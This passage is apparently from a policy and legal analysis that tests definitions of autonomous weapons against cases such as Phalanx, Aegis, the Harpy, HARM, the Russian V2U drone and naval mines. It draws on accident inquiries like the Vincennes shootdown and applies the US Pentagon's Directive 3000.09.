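The crew turns the automatic mode on, supervises it and can turn it off. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that guns like Phalanx normally run this way, but caution that little is public about each navy's rules. The time available also limits supervision. The British Rapier missile system, for comparison, takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. In that time, a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.8 kilometres. Scharre and Horowitz accept that operators of such defences may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement. However, the operators can stop the system from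 continuing, and because they are on the same ship, they can cut its power if the software fails.

A single Phalanx engagement is over quickly, but the crew can leave the automatic mode on for as long as it thinks an attack is possible. A person may therefore have switched Phalanx on hours before it fires, without knowing which missile it would target.

### Aegis with and without approval

Aegis, in service since the 1980s, is a much larger system that connects a warship's radars, computers and weapons. It can direct attacks as well as defend the ship. It has an automatic mode because a large raid could bring more missiles and aircraft than operators could handle one at a time.

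The first steps resemble those of Phalanx but cover a much larger area. Radar detects objects, and the system tracks them and helps rank them as threats. Air defence systems generally assess threats mainly by their path and speed. During an operation, crews also normally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into their systems and use these paths to mark out zones where it is safe to fire.

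The system's next step depends on which of its four modes the crew has chosen. For testing a definition, the most useful distinction is between modes with a person in the loop and modes with a person on the loop. Air defence systems of this type have both, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. With a person in the loop, an operator must approve every launch and may also be able to change or halt the process at several earlier points. With a person on the loop, the activated system can fire at anything that meets the set conditions unless the operator aborts.

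Boulanin and Verbruggen report that crews reserve the full automatic mode for defending their own ship against anti-ship cruise missiles. Work adds that the system can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

As with Iron Dome, an operator who approves a launch may have little time to check the information from the radar and computers. Human approval also does not guarantee a good decision. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that Aegis had tracked correctly.

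Aegis therefore provides two test cases. In the first, an operator has to approve each launch. In the second, the ship faces incoming cruise missiles in full automatic mode while an operator watches. The equipment is identical in both, and a crew can switch between them by changing a setting.

### The Harpy

The Harpy is a loitering munition that attacks radars, particularly those that guide anti-aircraft missiles. Israel developed it after the 1982 war in Lebanon, where its forces had successfully combined decoy drones with missiles that home in on radar signals. It belongs to the first generation of loitering munitions, from the late 1980s and early 1990s.

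Before launching a Harpy, people choose the area it will search and the kinds of radar it may attack. They do not need to know whether the area contains a radar or where one might be. After launch, the Harpy flies to the area along a programmed route or by satellite navigation and switches on a seeker that detects radar emissions. It compares each signal with a library of known hostile signatures. If a signal matches, the Harpy dives into the radar and explodes. If nothing matches before the flight ends, it destroys itself.

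In Sari's analysis, a match counts as approval for the attack. Nobody confirms the target, and the people who launched the Harpy cannot monitor what it is about to hit. The profile is narrow in that very few civilian objects emit the signals of a military air defence radar. But a match identifies only the emitter, not who is standing beside it or whether the radar is on the roof of a hospital.

Scharre and Horowitz use the weapon's range and speed to estimate how long it can act alone. It has a maximum range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours (500 ÷ 185), and longer if it flies more slowly. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can stay in the air for nine hours.

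It is harder to establish what the weapon does when it finds several radars. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that loitering munitions in this family may use programmed rules to rank targets and switch to a secondary target if they can't find the first. Their example is the Harpy NG, so the original Harpy may be simpler.

The original Harpy is the test case because it has only one operating mode. The Harpy NG and the related Harop also have a mode in which an operator watches through a video link and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop this way in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016.

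### HARM, a missile fired at a chosen radar

Like the Harpy, the American AGM-88 High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) attacks radars, which it finds by detecting their emissions. It differs from the Harpy in that, in the mode used here, an aircraft's crew picks out a specific enemy radar before firing. The missile then steers towards the source of the emissions, which corrects for errors in the original aim.

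HARM can fly about 90 kilometres at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so its flight lasts about four and a half minutes. Scharre and Horowitz argue that this makes the missile practically useless for searching. If a crew fired it in the hope of finding a radar, it would probably run out of fuel first. The Harpy can search for hours, so its crew can launch it with much less information.

They also point out that a loitering munition's sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's. The munition's crew, unlike the missile's, does not know its target because the two weapons differ in flight time, the area they cover and the way armed forces use them.

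The contrast is less clear for other missiles and modes. Sari notes that if a crew widens the conditions so that a missile's seeker can accept any target of a certain class within a search area, the missile becomes more like a Harpy. The American Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s was somewhere between the two. A crew would fire it towards a ship they had detected, but if it found nothing on arrival, it would fly a search pattern over the area the ship could have reached since launch. According to Work, it never saw combat.

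Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile is another intermediate case because its operators can assign it an area instead of a target. It searches that area for armoured vehicles and reportedly uses detailed radar images to reject cars, buses and buildings. SIPRI's survey left guided missiles out of its main dataset, partly because there were too many to map, but Boulanin and Verbruggen singled out Brimstone as the only one then in operation that could select a target itself. Calling a weapon a "homing missile" therefore does not establish whether the crew or the missile picked the target. The HARM test case avoids this problem by specifying that the crew has chosen one radar and that the missile goes after that radar.

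### The V2U, the modern control case

In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that Russia was using the V2U, a loitering munition that could use artificial intelligence to search for and select targets. The agency said the drone carried a small computer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor, which is powerful enough to run image-recognition software on board.

If this is right, the V2U follows the same broad steps as the Harpy but uses different evidence. The Harpy matches radio signals against a library, while the V2U would analyse pictures of the ground for something that resembles a target, such as a vehicle. Pictures allow it to attack many more kinds of object, including ones that emit no radio signals. Sari expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more types of target and more environments for much the same reason. Older systems mostly faced missiles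 and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Pictures are also easier to misread than radio signals, because a military lorry can look much like a civilian one, and smoke, trees or damage can hide the difference.

The evidence about the V2U is weaker than that about the older weapons. It comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, the country that uses the drone, and from captured hardware, which reveals more about what the drone contains than about how crews operate it. A powerful processor could be used to find targets without an operator, or only to track a vehicle that an operator has picked. There is similar uncertainty about the Turkish Kargu-2, whose reported use in Libya in 2020 is still disputed.

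The test case therefore assumes the reported mode, in which a crew sends the V2U towards an area without choosing a specific target, and the drone finds and attacks one. It must leave other facts open, including whether a crew can call off an attack and how long the drone can fly. Where a definition depends on one of these facts, the tester should try each possibility. Image-recognition software normally learns from examples before installation, and the agency's claim does not imply that the V2U keeps learning in flight.

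### The facts for each test

The table below lists the facts used in the later tests. A few of its headings need explaining, because ordinary words such as "search" could otherwise mean different things for different weapons.

A weapon "searches" if it scans or travels to find a target that nobody has pointed out to it. A mine that waits for a ship to come within sensor range is recorded as waiting, so that a tester can decide whether a particular definition treats waiting as searching. A weapon "discriminates" if it responds to some objects it senses and ignores others, however crude the criterion. "Chooses among candidates" is narrower and requires some way of ranking two or more objects that fit the profile. An influence mine discriminates but doesn't choose, because its counter skips ships in order of arrival rather than ranking them.

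"Moves" refers to movement towards a target, and the entry separates the part that moves from the part that stays in place. "Learns" means that the weapon changes its own rules through experience while in use. A ship counter does not learn, because its number changes with each valid ship but its counting rule stays the same. "Can be stopped" means that a person can prevent or halt an attack after activation, either without physically reaching the weapon or, for Phalanx and Aegis, from aboard the ship.

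| Weapon and mode | Searches | Discriminates between objects | Chooses among candidates | Moves | Learns | Can be stopped | How long it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine, moored and armed | No, waits for contact | No | No | No | No | No | Indefinitely, unless it has a timer |
| Influence mine, on the seabed with a ship counter | No, waits for a signal | Yes, by magnetic and acoustic effects | No, skips a set number of ships | No | No | No | Until it fires or a timer disables it; arming delay of up to a year |
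| CAPTOR, activated | Waits in place, using sonar | Yes, submarines from surface ships | Not known | Capsule stays; torpedo pursues | No | No | Until it fires or loses power |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Yes, by radar | Yes, by path and speed | Yes, most imminent threat first | Gun turns; ship carries it | No | Yes, but perhaps not before it first fires | As long as the crew leaves it on; engagements take seconds |
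| Aegis, approval for each launch | Yes, by radar | Yes, mainly by path and speed | Ranks threats; operator approves | Ship carries it; missiles pursue | No | Yes, no launch without approval | Continuous tracking; pauses for approval |
| Aegis, full automatic mode | Yes, by radar | Yes, mainly by path and speed | Yes | Ship carries it; missiles pursue | No | Yes, if the operator acts in time | As long as the crew leaves it on |
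| Harpy, after launch | Yes, over a set area | Yes, by a library of radar signals | Possibly, by programmed priority | Yes | No | No | At least 2.7 hours |
| HARM, fired at a chosen radar | No, homes in on the chosen radar | Yes, by radar emissions | No, the crew has chosen | Yes | No | Not in practice | About 4.5 minutes |
| V2U, reported mode | Yes, reportedly | Yes, reportedly by image | Reportedly selects; method not known | Yes | Not reported | Not known | Not known |

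## Which old weapons a definition ought to cover

Before applying any definition to these weapons, the tester needs to decide whether it should cover each one. People who want to leave an old weapon out usually argue that it has a safe record or that other law already governs it. The tester can check the first claim against accident inquiries and the second against the treaties on mines.

### Iran Air Flight 655

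On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain decided to fire, so the accident belongs with the test case in which an operator approves each launch. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

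The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately but could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so the crew had to identify it. An operator queried the aircraft's transponder, which answers by radio with a code, and read a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner never sent that code. It may have come from a military aircraft at the airfield, because the query stayed pointed there until someone moved it by hand.

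Another crew member then reported several times that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The tapes show it climbing, and the crew member's own screen would have shown the same. The officer in charge of air defence passed the report on without checking his own screen, and the large displays the captain relied on couldn't show altitude in real time. The captain had known of a possible threat for about four minutes, but he was busy with the gunboats for most of that time and had less than a minute to make the final decision.

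The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it made a difference, since an unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and kept closing would have looked dangerous at any altitude. Crist's view would imply that a better display might have saved the airliner, while Crowe's would imply that the captain mainly lacked time. Crowe still recommended redesigning the displays. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon promised new displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and it disciplined nobody.

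Testers should rely on inquiries like this one, not early statements. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving and had left its usual air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out.

The inquiry also noted that one of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on. A record that gave only the names of the ship's weapons would omit these details.

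### Phalanx in 1991 and 1996

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* hit the battleship USS *Missouri*, two or three miles away, with about four rounds. The *Missouri* had released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles off course. According to the US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, the gun, which was in automatic mode, "malfunctioned" and fired a short burst at the chaff. One round went through a bulkhead and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

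The Pentagon places this incident during a real attack, in which a British destroyer shot down an Iraqi missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, after another British ship had mistaken smoke from a burning oil well for a missile launch. In this version, sailors released the chaff because of that false alarm, and the gun, already set to engage automatically, locked on to it.

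The accounts also leave it unclear whether the gun was faulty. Phalanx should ignore anything below its minimum target speed, and chaff mostly drifts with the wind. Either something broke, as the Pentagon's wording suggests, or the settings let the chaff through. The difference may not matter much for a rule on autonomy, since nobody chose the chaff as a target in either case. The gun's criteria concern an object's path and speed, and don't take account of a friendly ship beyond it.

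During a naval exercise in the Pacific in 1996, an American A-6 Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* to shoot at, but the destroyer's Phalanx gun tracked and hit the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the area it could engage.

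### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a land-based American missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Like Aegis, it has both automatic and human-approved modes, but it isn't one of the test cases. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, cite a description of Patriot as "nearly autonomous", needing a person only for the final decision to launch.

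On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that, like HARM, homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The battery also received no reply when it queried whether the Tornado was friendly, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew fired because they believed a missile was coming at them. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

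On the *Vincennes*, crew members reported the wrong altitude although the computer had the right one. In the Tornado case, the operators accepted the computer's wrong classification. A rule that merely required human approval would have changed neither outcome, because people approved both attacks.

### Whether the record justifies an exemption

Navies publish little about how long their guns spend in automatic mode, so outsiders cannot work out an accident rate. Supporters of an exemption can fairly reply that these accidents are few for weapons that dozens of countries have used for decades, but a crew that rarely switches the mode on would have a clean record even if its gun were unsafe.

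The record also comes mostly from places with few civilians, and even there Phalanx guns have hit a friendly ship and a friendly aircraft. An exemption that names the weapon would still apply if the owner moved it to a crowded harbour or beside a civilian airport.

Mines do not have a safe record. Crowe's review of the *Vincennes* inquiry listed Iran's indiscriminate mine-laying and the damage to the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* among the events that had made American crews tense. The Harpy is harder to judge because its users have published little about what it has hit.

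A weapon's good record is a reason to impose lighter duties on it, such as keeping a trained operator at the console, but a poor reason to define it as non-autonomous. Under that definition, the rule would impose no duties on the weapon, even if its record later got worse.

### Mines and the law that governs them

Two treaties deal specifically with the kinds of mines relevant here. One is Hague Convention VIII, which states adopted in 1907 after both sides in the Russo-Japanese War had used contact mines so freely that the mines endangered commercial shipping. The convention bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless soon after the crew that laid them loses control of them, and it bans moored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose. It also requires those who lay mines to take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and to give notice of danger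 zones.

Amended Protocol II to the CCW, agreed in 1996, defines a mine as a munition placed on or near "the ground or other surface area" that explodes when a person or vehicle comes near. Parties must record where they lay mines and clear them after the fighting, and some anti-personnel mines must destroy or disable themselves after a set time.

According to Sari, delegations in the Geneva talks have generally assumed that Amended Protocol II deals with mines and booby-traps. In a 2025 paper, the United States called it "a sound legal framework" for landmines and booby-traps. That view is reasonable for those weapons. However, Article 1 limits the protocol to use on land, including beaches and river crossings, and expressly excludes anti-ship mines at sea or in inland waterways. A drafter who excludes "mines" from a definition because the protocol governs them would therefore also exclude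 naval mines, which it does not govern.

Hague VIII fills only part of the gap, because its rules on mines concern only automatic contact mines. Influence mines, which explode without being touched, fall outside its wording. Nasu and Letts explain that states and courts have since applied the convention's basic restrictions to all types of naval mine, as customary law. In 1986, for example, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had breached the principles behind Hague VIII by mining Nicaraguan waters without warning shipping. The San Remo Manual, an influential restatement of naval law by experts, accordingly defines a mine as an explosive device laid in the water or seabed to damage, sink or deter ships, whatever sets it off.

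CAPTOR is harder to classify. Its capsule fits the San Remo definition because it is laid in the water to sink submarines. But when it detects a submarine, it releases a torpedo, and Hague VIII separately requires torpedoes to become harmless once they miss. The law of mines probably governs the capsule while it waits, and the law of torpedoes governs the attack. Nasu and Letts caution that "torpedo" has no legal definition, and that it is hard to tell when a self-guided weapon has missed.

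| Weapon | Hague VIII (1907) | Amended Protocol II (1996) | Customary law on naval mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine at sea | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| Influence mine at sea | Does not apply by its wording | Does not apply | Applies |
| CAPTOR | Only the torpedo rule, after release | Does not apply | Probably applies to the capsule |
| Landmine | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |

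Even where this law applies, it mostly concerns where people lay mines, whom they warn and what happens to mines that drift. Nasu and Letts observe that it regulates how armed forces use a mine rather than the mine's characteristics. It does not require a mine to distinguish a tanker from a destroyer. Publishing a danger zone partly makes up for this, because a mine stays in place and ships can avoid the area, but it does not protect a ship that never receives the notice.

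No treaty deals specifically with Phalanx, Aegis or the Harpy, but governments can argue that a new rule needn't cover them because the general law of armed conflict already does. That law applies to every weapon, so the same argument would exempt the V2U and any future weapon. Other law justifies leaving a weapon out only if it addresses the same danger as the new rule.

### The dispute over existing weapons

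Enemark told the British Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that disagreement over how broadly to define autonomy has often slowed the Geneva talks. In March 2026, some delegations objected that the draft might cover existing weapons such as homing missiles, which armed forces can use lawfully. Britain had argued in 2018 that Phalanx detects targets within parameters set by a person but does not select them by its own reasoning. If selecting a target requires such reasoning, it's hard to name a weapon in service that selects its targets.

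The practical case for exempting ship defences is stronger. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles into the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The crew had watched the aircraft for an hour, and the captain had decided not to engage it. Afterwards, the US Navy gave its commanders more freedom to fire first, and the *Vincennes* was operating under those rules a year later. A treaty that made crews wait for approval during a missile attack could get people killed, and few navies would sign it.

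A treaty can cover a weapon without banning it. It could permit Phalanx on conditions that most crews probably meet already, for instance that the gun fires only at missiles and aircraft and that someone aboard can shut it off. Conditions also handle upgrades better than exemptions by name do. Aegis gained the ability to intercept ballistic missiles in 2005, which probably required more automation, so a clause that exempted "Aegis" in 1988 would now exempt a different weapon. But conditions can also have unclear thresholds, such as "few civilians nearby".

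Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, wants a broad scope. In *Box I* (2025), a statement to the Geneva group, it asked states not to narrow the draft description further and to leave a precise definition to treaty negotiations. It argued that states must consider a wide range of systems before they can write adequate bans and duties. The coalition also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban need not affect a gun built to shoot down missiles.

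Opponents of a broad description have reason to doubt that it will be used only for discussion. Drafters reuse old definitions, as Cavello and colleagues found, so the description could end up in a treaty with strict prohibitions. States that own the weapons it covers may therefore resist it even if they'd accept light duties. Negotiators would probably do best to settle the duties and the scope together.

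Bode and Watts object to treating air defence as a harmless exception. They say armies and navies handed tasks to machines one upgrade at a time, until operators had moved from active control to passive supervision. Noticing within seconds that the machine is wrong, the job left to operators, is a small task but nearly impossible to do well. Several short-range systems in their catalogue take about six seconds from detection to firing. Bode and Watts argue that because armed forces now treat this limited role as normal, it has become an unspoken standard for human control and undercuts the talks on setting a better one. They want the law to require that operators understand how the system picks targets, know enough about the situation, and can question the machine's choice as well as abort the attack.

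They give good evidence that supervision is often weak. Six seconds is very little time to question a computer's judgment, and the loss of the Tornado shows the possible result. But they studied in detail only systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft, and those cases can show how control fails but not how often. They also contrast the *Vincennes* with the frigate USS *Sides*, which lacked Aegis. The *Sides* had the same radar data but held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a warplane. Unlike the *Vincennes*, though, the *Sides* wasn't fighting gunboats at the time, so Aegis may not explain the difference.

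The claim that a standard is spreading is less certain. Bode and Watts say that policymakers have left the standard implicit, which makes the claim hard to confirm. A government might accept six seconds against a missile over open water but not for an attack on people in a town. If Bode and Watts are right, though, an exemption for air defence would write an existing practice into law. Their evidence is enough to reject the argument that air defence should be exempt because a person at the console is sufficient protection.

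### Intended answers under two purposes

A drafter could write a rule to prevent unlawful attacks or to control new technology, and that choice determines whether the definition should cover most of the old weapons. Nasu and Letts quote a sentence from the Geneva group's 2019 conclusions that includes both purposes. It requires the use of weapons "based on emerging technologies" to comply with the law of armed conflict, including the duties to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

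If the rule is meant to prevent unlawful attacks, there is reason to cover any weapon that can attack something no person has individually chosen, because nobody has checked that the particular ship, aircraft or vehicle is a lawful target. If it is meant to control new technology, there is reason to cover weapons that find targets by methods armed forces have little experience with. In these test cases, those are weapons that recognise targets in images using software trained on examples.

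Aegis with human approval is the hardest case. A definition can reasonably leave it out, even though it produced the deadliest accident described here, because the captain chose the aircraft. The problems were the displays, the crew's reports and the short time available. The crew of a ship with no computers could make the same mistake, and rules on identification and training would address it more directly than a rule on autonomy. Crootof, who treats rushed approval as no real approval, might answer "covered", and so might Bode and Watts. A tester who agrees with them should also run the test with that answer.

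Whether a definition should cover contact mines is also debatable, because Hague VIII regulates them by name. A drafter who thinks that treaty is sufficient could exclude the weapons it governs, and the definition would still cover influence mines.

| Weapon and mode | Preventing unlawful attacks | Controlling new technology | Do the answers differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine, moored and armed | Covered: any ship that touches it can set it off | Not covered: a nineteenth-century design | Yes |
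| Influence mine, on the seabed with a ship counter | Covered: the counter can leave a civilian ship as the victim | Not covered: sensors and settings long in use | Yes |
| CAPTOR, activated | Covered: nobody checks which submarine it attacks | Not covered: in service from 1979, now retired | Yes |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Covered: it can fire at an object nobody chose | Not covered: in service since 1980 | Yes |
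| Aegis, approval for each launch | Not covered: a person chooses each target | Not covered: in service since the 1980s | No |
| Aegis, full automatic mode | Covered: it can fire unless an operator intervenes in time | Not covered: in service since the 1980s | Yes |
| Harpy, after launch | Covered: nobody checks the radar or what surrounds it | Not covered: it matches signals against a stored library | Yes |
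| HARM, fired at a chosen radar | Not covered: the crew has chosen the radar | Not covered: a familiar homing missile | No |
| V2U, reported mode | Covered: it reportedly finds and attacks targets nobody chose | Covered: it reportedly uses AI to recognise them | No |

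## The Pentagon's definition tested

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that do some of their own targeting. It replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. It binds only the Pentagon, so the test for an Israeli or Russian weapon is how the directive would apply if American forces wanted to buy the same weapon.

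One stated aim of the directive is to reduce failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. This aim is close to preventing unlawful attacks, so the test uses the intended answers already given for that purpose. The purpose of controlling new technology would fit poorly, because the United States meant the definition to describe weapons like Aegis and Phalanx. It explained this in reply to a December 2023 United Nations resolution seeking governments' views, adding that it wrote the definition after surveying its own forces' practice.

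### The definitions and their elements

The directive classes a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon must therefore meet five conditions:

1. It is a weapon system.
2. Someone has activated it.
3. It can select targets. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.
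4. It can engage them.
5. It can do both without any further step by an operator, who is the person operating the weapon or the platform that carries it.

Operator-supervised systems are a subset of these. Their design must let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time its shot and home in on them, as long as the operator still decides what to attack.

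The 2012 text had "a human operator", as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, compared the two versions clause by clause in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* and found the core of the definition unchanged. Scharre thought the most significant clarification was a new definition of "specific target group", a phrase that had caused considerable confusion. It now means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class of targets or a specific type, such as one model of tank.

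The definitions also overlap, because the Pentagon defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what someone intends them to do. A drone that can pick its own targets meets both definitions if its owner intends to use it only on targets an operator has picked.

### Mines, with and without the exclusions

The directive lists seven exclusions, including mines, cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. To see how many systems the directive would cover without these exclusions, the tester can first apply the definition alone.

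Without the list, the influence mine meets every condition. A crew activates it by arming it. It then compares each ship's magnetic and acoustic effects with its settings and explodes under one that fits, without further action by an operator. CAPTOR also meets every condition, since its sonar picks out a submarine, which its torpedo then attacks.

Whether a contact mine meets the definition is less certain, because the word "identifying" can be read in two ways. If identifying a target means telling it apart from other objects, the mine doesn't qualify, because it explodes against whatever strikes it. If it means only that the weapon, rather than a person, determines which object is attacked, the mine qualifies. Lundgren and Wood count even landmines as autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition, which implies the broader reading. The directive doesn't settle which reading is correct,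 and this has never been necessary because it excludes mines.

With its list of exclusions, the definition covers neither the contact mine nor the influence mine. Both are under-inclusions, because the definition's purpose gives a reason to cover them. The influence mine is excluded only because the list contains the word "mines."

The directive does not say why it excludes mines, but another of its requirements may help explain the exclusion. Autonomous weapons must complete their engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or get more input from an operator. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. A moored contact mine with no timer would be very hard to reconcile with this requirement.

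CAPTOR is still hard to classify even with the list, because the directive doesn't define "mines". The US Navy called CAPTOR a mine, and officials would probably have applied the exclusion to it. But the directive expressly applies to guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", and CAPTOR attacks submarines with a guided torpedo. The Navy has retired CAPTOR, but Hammerhead, its planned successor, would raise the same question.

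### Phalanx, Aegis and the review exemption

In automatic mode, Phalanx is an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition. It selects targets by their path and speed and fires without waiting for an operator. It qualifies even though the crew can turn it off, because the definition expressly includes weapons that operators can override.

That does not stop the US Navy from using Phalanx. Coverage brings duties, and the most demanding is senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar trio must approve it again before it enters service. The directive spares some defensive weapons this review. To qualify under the exemption that fits Phalanx, a weapon must meet all of these conditions:

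- It is operator-supervised, so a person can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- It selects and engages materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people.
- It provides local defence.
- It intercepts attempted attacks that are time-critical or that come in such numbers as to saturate the defences.
- It protects an installation with personnel, or a platform with people on board.

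A Phalanx on a crewed destroyer, firing at incoming missiles, clearly meets the last four conditions. The second condition also covers aircraft, which Scharre lists among the objects that count as materiel, so the exemption extends to guns that can shoot down a plane with its crew inside, as happened to the A-6 in 1996.

Phalanx may not meet the supervision condition, because it can fire before anyone has time to object. The gun on the USS *Jarrett* hit a friendly battleship with about four rounds. If one mistaken burst is an unacceptable level of damage, Phalanx cannot be supervised as the directive requires, and a new gun of the same kind would need senior review. The gun qualifies if supervision means only that the crew can prevent a second burst. The directive does not specify what level of damage is unacceptable. Since the drafters had Phalanx in mind, they presumably meant the more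 lenient reading, but a tester cannot establish that from the text.

Aegis in full automatic mode gets the same result, as long as crews use that mode as they reportedly do, to defend their own ship against cruise missiles. Putting Aegis on a ship with nobody aboard would have needed senior approval under the 2012 directive, Scharre explains. The 2023 version has a separate exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and it drops the conditions about local defence and time-critical attacks. Oddly, the new exemption is looser where supervision is weaker, since no operator is on board to cut the power.

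The definition covers Aegis even when an operator approves each launch. That mode ought to fall outside it, because a person chooses every target. But the system "can" select and engage targets by itself after a change of settings, and the rule on senior review expressly includes weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. This over-inclusion is fairly harmless, because the directive mostly regulates equipment, and the automatic mode would bring the same equipment under it anyway. An Aegis built with no automatic mode would count as semi-autonomous.

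The deputy secretary of defense can waive a required review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre points out that the 2012 text required the reviewing officials to request a waiver together, while the new text allows any one of them to request it.

### The Harpy, HARM and the V2U

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Harpy as "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Since 2023 there has been little doubt that it is. Before then, one could argue that the people who launch it select a target group, namely every radar of certain kinds in a certain area. The new definition of "specific target group" rules out that argument because a type of radar is not a discrete group. The Harpy itself identifies the individual radar and dives into it, and it cannot be called back. It is also not a supervised defence, so an American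 version would need senior review.

HARM is semi-autonomous in the mode tested here because the crew has selected one radar and the missile only homes in on it. If the crew could change a setting and send the missile to look for any radar of a given type, it would count as autonomous in every mode because of the word "can" in the definition.

The V2U drone meets the Pentagon's definition if it works as Ukraine's military intelligence agency reports. It is not known whether its crew can abort an attack, but this would affect only whether the drone counts as operator-supervised. It would need senior review either way, because the exemptions for supervised weapons apply only to defence. If the onboard computer only follows a vehicle that an operator has already picked, the drone is semi-autonomous.

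| Test case and mode | Intended answer | Verdict without the exclusions | Verdict with the exclusions | Result | Would a new American version need senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine, moored and armed | Covered | Cannot be settled | Not covered | Under-inclusion | No |
| Influence mine, with a ship counter | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Under-inclusion | No |
| CAPTOR, activated | Covered | Covered | Cannot be settled | "Mines" undefined | Depends on the same word |
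| Phalanx, automatic mode | Covered | Covered | Covered | Match | No, if supervision is adequate |
| Aegis, approval for each launch | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Over-inclusion | No, if its automatic mode is exempt |
| Aegis, full automatic mode | Covered | Covered | Covered | Match | No, if supervision is adequate |
| Harpy, after launch | Covered | Covered | Covered | Match | Yes |
| HARM, fired at a chosen radar | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Match | No |
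| V2U, reported mode | Covered | Covered | Covered | Match | Yes |

### When the tank formation scatters

The phrase "specific target group" is enough to classify the Harpy, but it is harder to apply when the group moves. In an example from Just Security, aerial reconnaissance spots a particular formation of enemy tanks. When a brigade's drone swarm arrives to attack it 20 minutes later, the tanks have split up to look for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

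The case is easy at launch, because a particular formation of enemy tanks is one of the directive's examples. After the tanks scatter, two readings are possible. If the operator selected those particular tanks, they remain the selected targets wherever they go. But if the operator selected a formation, the selection lapsed when the tanks stopped being a discrete group.

The problem with the first reading is how the drones would recognise the tanks. A tank moving at 40 kilometres an hour can cover about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so if nobody has watched the tanks since the first sighting, they could be anywhere in a circle of some 560 square kilometres. That is more than three times the area that the cancelled LOCAAS could search. Drones that can recognise only the model would attack any tank of that type they found, rather than a specific target group.

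Changing one fact at a time shows where the answer turns:

- If the drones, or another aircraft, have followed each tank since the operator chose it, the targets are still the ones the operator selected. The swarm is semi-autonomous.
- If the drones send back pictures and an operator picks the targets again, the swarm is also semi-autonomous.
- If the drones have lost the tanks and search an area where other units have the same model, they are selecting for themselves. The swarm is autonomous.
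- If the drones have lost the tanks but the brigade is fairly confident that no other tanks are nearby, the text does not settle the matter.

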